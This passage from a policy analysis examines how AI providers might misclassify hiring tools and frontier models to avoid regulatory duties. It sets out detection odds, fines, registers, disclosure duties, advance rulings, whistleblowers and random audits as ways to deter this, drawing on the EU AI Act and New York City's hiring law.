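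An anti-circumvention clause should refer to the purpose of the particular category instead of the aims of the whole law. For hiring, legislators could write the category's purpose into the law and add that the category applies whatever form the software takes. Few people would then dispute that renaming a CV-ranker defeats that purpose. Legislators could also list arrangements that the clause never covers, such as removing a ranking function.

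Legislators would have to make a harder choice between capability and certainty for the compute threshold, and the AI Act's negotiators may have settled on a number partly because they disagreed about what it represented. If legislators still cannot agree, the AI model in Case D keeps its current classification under the third paragraph of the model clause. A capable model would then keep its lighter duties, but an official who reclassified it would be making a choice that the legislature had avoided.

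## Finding and deterring false classification

A well-worded risk category does little if nobody checks how providers apply it. Under the AI Act, providers classify their own products, and even a hiring tool that its provider admits is high-risk can normally be sold without an outside inspection. A provider willing to misclassify a product will therefore consider how much it could save and how likely an authority is to find out.

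### When a false category pays

Suppose a provider can save €400,000 by putting its hiring tool in a lighter category than it should, and the fine for doing so is €2 million. If the provider cares only about money, it gains from the false category when

*saving* > *chance of detection* × *fine*

A €2 million fine deters this provider only if the chance of detection exceeds 20%, because at 20% the expected fine equals the €400,000 the provider gains from false classification. At 10%, the expected fine is €200,000, so the provider comes out €200,000 ahead on average.

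An authority that discovers a false category will usually also order the provider to comply. If this happens early, the provider pays the fine and loses its saving, so the chance of detection needed to deter it falls to 400,000 ÷ 2,400,000, or about 17%. If it happens after five years, the provider will have kept much of the saving.

Yew and colleagues quote €400,000 as the upper estimate of the cost of bringing a system into compliance. They credit the figure to a 2024 study of AI practitioners by Koh, Grosse and Apruzzese, but the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had already used it in 2021. Most of it was the cost of setting up a quality management system from nothing, and many companies already have one. Yew and colleagues also quote an estimate that compliance adds up to 17% to development costs, from a 2021 article by Laurer, Renda and Yeung of the Centre for European Policy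 Studies. Laurer and colleagues explained that the 17% applied only to a firm that did not already meet any of the requirements. Developers who falsely classify a system will therefore often save less than these amounts, which makes them easier to deter.

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three maximum fines:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice;
- €15 million or 3% for breaching other main duties, including a provider's duties for high-risk systems;
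- €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request.

Yew and colleagues cite the AI Act's highest fine as a reason for firms to keep to the letter of the Act, but a misclassified hiring tool would normally attract the 3% fine. The maximum for a large company is a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, and the European Union's AI Omnibus extended this lower maximum to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies for the two lower tiers of fines.

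The table shows what this means for four invented companies that could each save €400,000.

| Company's turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed, from the fine alone |
|---|---|---|
| €5 million (small) | €150,000 | No chance is high enough |
| €40 million (medium-sized) | €1.2 million | 33% |
| €120 million (small mid-cap) | €3.6 million | 11% |
| €1 billion (large) | €30 million | 1.3% |

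The fine alone cannot deter the smallest company, even if the authority catches every offender. Legislators could raise the maximum, but a fine large enough to deter the company might also bankrupt one that made an honest mistake. Making compliance cheaper seems better. The Omnibus partly does this by letting small companies use simplified documentation and quality management. If compliance cost the smallest company only €30,000, a fine of €150,000 would deter it once the chance of detection exceeded 20%.

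Authorities will set most fines well below the maximum, so deterring false classification in real cases would take higher chances of detection than the table shows. But a company that misclassifies its product also risks losing customers or having to withdraw the product, and many companies obey the law without calculating the odds of being caught.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried letting employers decide for themselves whether they are covered by Local Law 144, a law on hiring software that took effect in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use such software in the city unless they ensure that a bias audit was done and provide the required notices. The auditor must be independent, and the employer must repeat the audit every year and publish a summary. An employer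 that breaks the law can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process.

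In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked how many employers had published the required documents. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for them as job applicants might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, only 14 had published an audit.

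These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool fell outside the definition. It might have kept a completed audit private, sent the notice to applicants directly, or put the documents where the students did not find them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others should have complied. The sample was also mainly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

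The employers' explanations suggest that the definition mattered. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. One employer had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. This does not prove that employers misdescribed their hiring, but one that wanted to would have had little to fear from members of the public.

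Employers may also have published mainly favourable results. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects people from one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, though not proof of it. Only nine of the 386 published ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market fail this test. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad result could help an applicant sue, so an employer might prefer to risk the city's fine.

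A later search had similar results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for hundreds of hours and had found 116 published audits by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because some of this software may only store applications and not every large company recruits in New York City. The record of compliance was also incomplete, because the city kept no public register of audits and some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

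Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) gives an innocent explanation for some of the missing audits. Some employers had stopped using the tools altogether, even though the city had brought no enforcement actions by September 2024. Their applicants no longer faced the risk that the law addresses.

### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's enforcement agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

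If all 17 were real breaches, the agency had found about 6% of them. A 6% chance of a €2 million fine amounts to an expected fine of €120,000, much less than the €400,000 saving in the earlier example. This is only a rough illustration, because the Comptroller had not established that the potential problems were breaches. It may also overstate the chance of detection, since the agency was reviewing companies that had published something. A company that wrongly considered itself outside the law and published nothing would have been harder to find.

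The agency mostly waited for complaints, but applicants rarely know what software an employer uses or how much weight it gives the results. Those who wanted to complain had trouble reaching the right office. When the auditors rang the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of the calls. The agency's staff also failed to use their own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing companies and watching demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration would be particularly useful in Case A, because it would show the "document organiser" ranking applicants.

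### Uncertain categories and official self-reports

Providers can also misclassify systems because the categories are unclear. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, assessed 106 systems under a draft of the AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be lower-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. Legislators changed the classification rules before adopting the Act, and the Commission has since drafted guidelines, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. But appliedAI's assessors had no product to sell, so the 40% reflects real uncertainty, and a provider could have classified any of those systems as lower-risk without lying.

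Public bodies also classify their own systems. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House's Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that are presumed high-impact, but an agency can decide that its own system is an exception. Applying the safeguards takes time and staff, so an agency has a reason to conclude that its software merely informs an official's decision, even though it has no sales to lose.

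City & State (2026) reported in August that New York City relies on its agencies to report the AI tools they use. After the state Comptroller's criticism, a spokesperson for the city's technology office pointed out that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That is some evidence of better reporting, but the number could also have risen because agencies bought more tools. Without an independent search, nobody can tell how many tools the agencies left out.

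### Registering exempted systems

The AI Act's public register could help authorities find misclassified systems. Under Articles 6(4) and 49(2), a provider that uses Article 6(3) to exempt a system from the high-risk category must register it there. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to abolish this requirement because it considered the burden disproportionate for systems that their providers had concluded were not high-risk. Providers would still have had to write an assessment and give it to an authority on request.

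In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a civil society coalition including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch argues that the right to request an assessment is much less useful if the authority does not know who has written one. This seems a decisive objection to abolishing the register, because an inspector cannot request the assessment of a product they have never heard of.

The European Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty but shortened the entry. The preamble to the Omnibus calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but says simpler entries are more proportionate. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, a provider must still give its contact details, the system's name, intended purpose and status, and the filter condition it relies on. It no longer has to list the countries where the system is available or submit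 the "short summary of the grounds" for the exemption required by the original wording, which is preserved in Statewatch's *Annex II*.

Providers gain little from the shorter entry, because they must write the full assessment anyway and presumably know where they sell their products. The public loses more than providers gain, because a researcher can see that a provider considers its recruitment tool "preparatory" but not why, and an authority in Portugal cannot tell from the entry whether Portuguese employers can buy the tool. EDRi also fears that the change will make it harder to track systems across countries.

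Even a short entry is useful for Case C. If the company registers its extraction, scoring and shortlisting modules separately, an inspector searching the company's name will see all three and can ask whether customers use them together. The register is much less useful for Case A, whose provider never claims the exemption and so never registers. To find such products, an authority would have to check which of the tools recruiters buy are missing from the database.

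The 3% fine applies to failing to register a high-risk system but not to failing to register an exempted one, so the fine for an unregistered exempted system depends on each country's own law. The Omnibus closes this gap only for systems supervised by the EU's AI Office, which can fine a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act.

### Disclosure schemes

Tax authorities discover avoidance through mandatory reporting as well as audits. Since 2004, people who design or sell certain tax schemes in the United Kingdom have had to report them to the tax authority, HMRC. The duty depends on "hallmarks", features that often accompany avoidance, such as a fee that rises with the tax saved or a wish to keep the scheme confidential. HMRC gives the scheme a number, and taxpayers who use the scheme put that number on their returns. HMRC therefore learns how the scheme works and who is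 using it. Reporting a scheme does not mean it is unlawful. The EU adopted a similar duty for cross-border tax arrangements in 2018.

A disclosure duty for AI could use hallmarks that an outsider can observe. A provider might have to notify the authority when it

- moves a product to a lighter category without materially changing the software,
- sells separate modules that most customers run in sequence,
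- describes as general a product that accepts CVs and returns a ranking, or
- stops training a model just below a compute threshold.

These hallmarks roughly match the test cases. The developer in Case D would have to report a model trained with 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the Commission could then decide whether to test it. The notice could be a single page, and filing it would not be an admission of wrongdoing.

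A dishonest provider might not send the notice, but an authority can prove a failure to disclose more easily than a false statement of purpose, because it needs to show only that the product had the hallmark and that no notice arrived. The greater practical problem is that cautious companies may report everything, leaving officials with thousands of harmless notices to read. The hallmarks would have to be narrow, and the authority would have to drop those that rarely led to a reclassification.

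In 2022 the EU Court of Justice struck down part of the EU's tax disclosure rules because requiring lawyers to notify other advisers of those advisers' reporting duties interfered with lawyer-client confidentiality. An AI law could mostly avoid this problem by placing the disclosure duty on the provider rather than its advisers. Leaving advisers out would weaken an AI law less than a tax law, because a company rarely needs specialist advice to relabel a CV-ranking system.

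### Advance rulings

An authority could decide which category applies before a product goes on sale if the provider honestly does not know. EU customs law offers a close model, because importers also must classify products into categories with different costs. An importer can ask for a ruling on which tariff heading covers its goods, and the ruling binds customs authorities throughout the EU, normally for three years. The ruling covers only goods that match its description, so it does not protect an importer that described its goods too favourably.

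The same condition would suit AI. A provider could submit its manual, its sales presentation and a working copy of the system, and the ruling would protect the provider as long as all three still accurately represented the system. The ruling would lapse if an update changed the relevant functions, for example by adding a score to a program that had only extracted text. To stop providers from seeking a favorable ruling in one country after another, authorities could refuse a second application for the same product and keep their rulings in a shared database, as customs authorities do.

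Rulings would help with the kind of uncertainty that appliedAI found, but a provider that plans to deceive the authority will not apply for one. Rulings also take staff away from inspections. If each ruling takes one official five working days, ten officials who each work 200 days a year could issue 400 rulings but would have no time for anything else. The authority could reduce this workload by publishing its rulings with trade secrets removed, because the next provider with a similar product could read the answer instead of applying.

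### Who has to prove the category?

To punish a false classification, an authority must examine the product and prove that its category is wrong. Suppose it examines 30% of the products in a market and can prove its case against half of the misclassified ones it examines. The chance of detection is then 30% × 50% = 15%, which is below the 20% needed in the first example. If a change in the burden of proof let the authority succeed in 80% of those cases, the chance would rise to 24% without any more inspections.

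A legislature could make this change by presuming a system's purpose from its observable features. For example, the law could presume that software which ranks CVs against a vacancy is for hiring. The provider in Case A could rebut the presumption by showing that its customers use the tool for something else. This is fair because the provider, unlike the authority, has the customer list. Colorado's proposed presumption about influential rankings places the burden on employers for a similar reason.

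As in the model anti-circumvention clause, the presumption should determine only the category, and the authority should still have to prove the facts that justify a fine. A provider that has merely failed to rebut the presumption would have to meet the heavier duties from then on.

Authorities can also make relabelling riskier by asking direct questions. If an authority asks the provider in Case A whether recruiters use its tool to rank applicants, an honest answer would give the authority the evidence it needs. If the provider answers "no", it has moved from avoidance to evasion by giving false information, and it faces the separate fine of up to 1% of turnover.

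### Whistleblowers

The people who know a description is false often work for the company. In Case A, the sales staff know what they tell recruiters, and the engineers know they built the program to compare applicants. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It forbids retaliation, and if a whistleblower suffers a disadvantage after reporting, the employer must show it had another reason. The AI Office opened an online channel for confidential reports in November 2025.

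The directive does not provide for rewards. The US Internal Revenue Service pays whistleblowers 15% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. On the same terms, an engineer who exposed the false classification in the first example could receive €300,000 to €600,000 from the €2 million fine, which might make up for a damaged career. Rewards also attract weak or malicious claims that officials have to investigate. Rewards may be hard to justify in disputes about an unclear category, but the case for them is stronger when the whistleblower has documents showing that the company knew its description was false.

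Whistleblowers are less useful when nobody has hidden anything. An employee of the developer in Case D could report only that the company had stopped training early, which its compute records already show.

### Independent audits

Yew and colleagues recommend independent risk assessments. They note that, under the AI Act's preamble, outside assessment is meant to expand eventually but is limited for now because certifiers lack experience. Among the listed uses, the Act currently provides for outside assessment only in biometrics, so providers still assess their own hiring tools.

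According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits may show whether a developer follows its own safety rules. They are less likely to reveal a company that has wrongly placed itself outside the law's scope, because such a company will not hire an auditor. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness.

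An auditor whom the provider chooses and pays may also hesitate to give bad news. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

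The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each change contributed. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging what software is for. Even so, an AI authority could adopt the same arrangement by charging every provider of recruitment software a small fee and using the money to audit a random sample of products, including those whose providers deny that the law covers them. Random selection would give every provider some chance of an audit and let researchers estimate how often providers misclassify their systems, which the New York studies could not do.

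### Are the authorities ready?

All these tools need officials to use them, and many EU countries have been slow to provide them. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and their lateness contributed to the postponement of the high-risk rules. Late designation also affects equality bodies and other public institutions that protect fundamental rights, because under the Omnibus they request a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority and need it to be able to respond.

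The AI Office supervises the assistant in Case B if the same company built both the assistant and the underlying model. National authorities would normally handle Cases A and C. If a national authority suspects a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, but may wait up to four months to learn whether the Office will.

The AI Office has strong powers over the systems it supervises. It can enter business premises, question staff, order a company to preserve data, and demand access to a system and an explanation of it. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. It can also recover the full cost of an investigation from a company that has broken the rules, which would help an office with few staff.

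Under the EU's general rules on market surveillance, national authorities can obtain product samples under a cover identity, a simpler power that may be just as useful against false descriptions. An inspector posing as a recruiter could ask the company in Case A for a demonstration, and the sales staff would probably explain what the "document organiser" is for.
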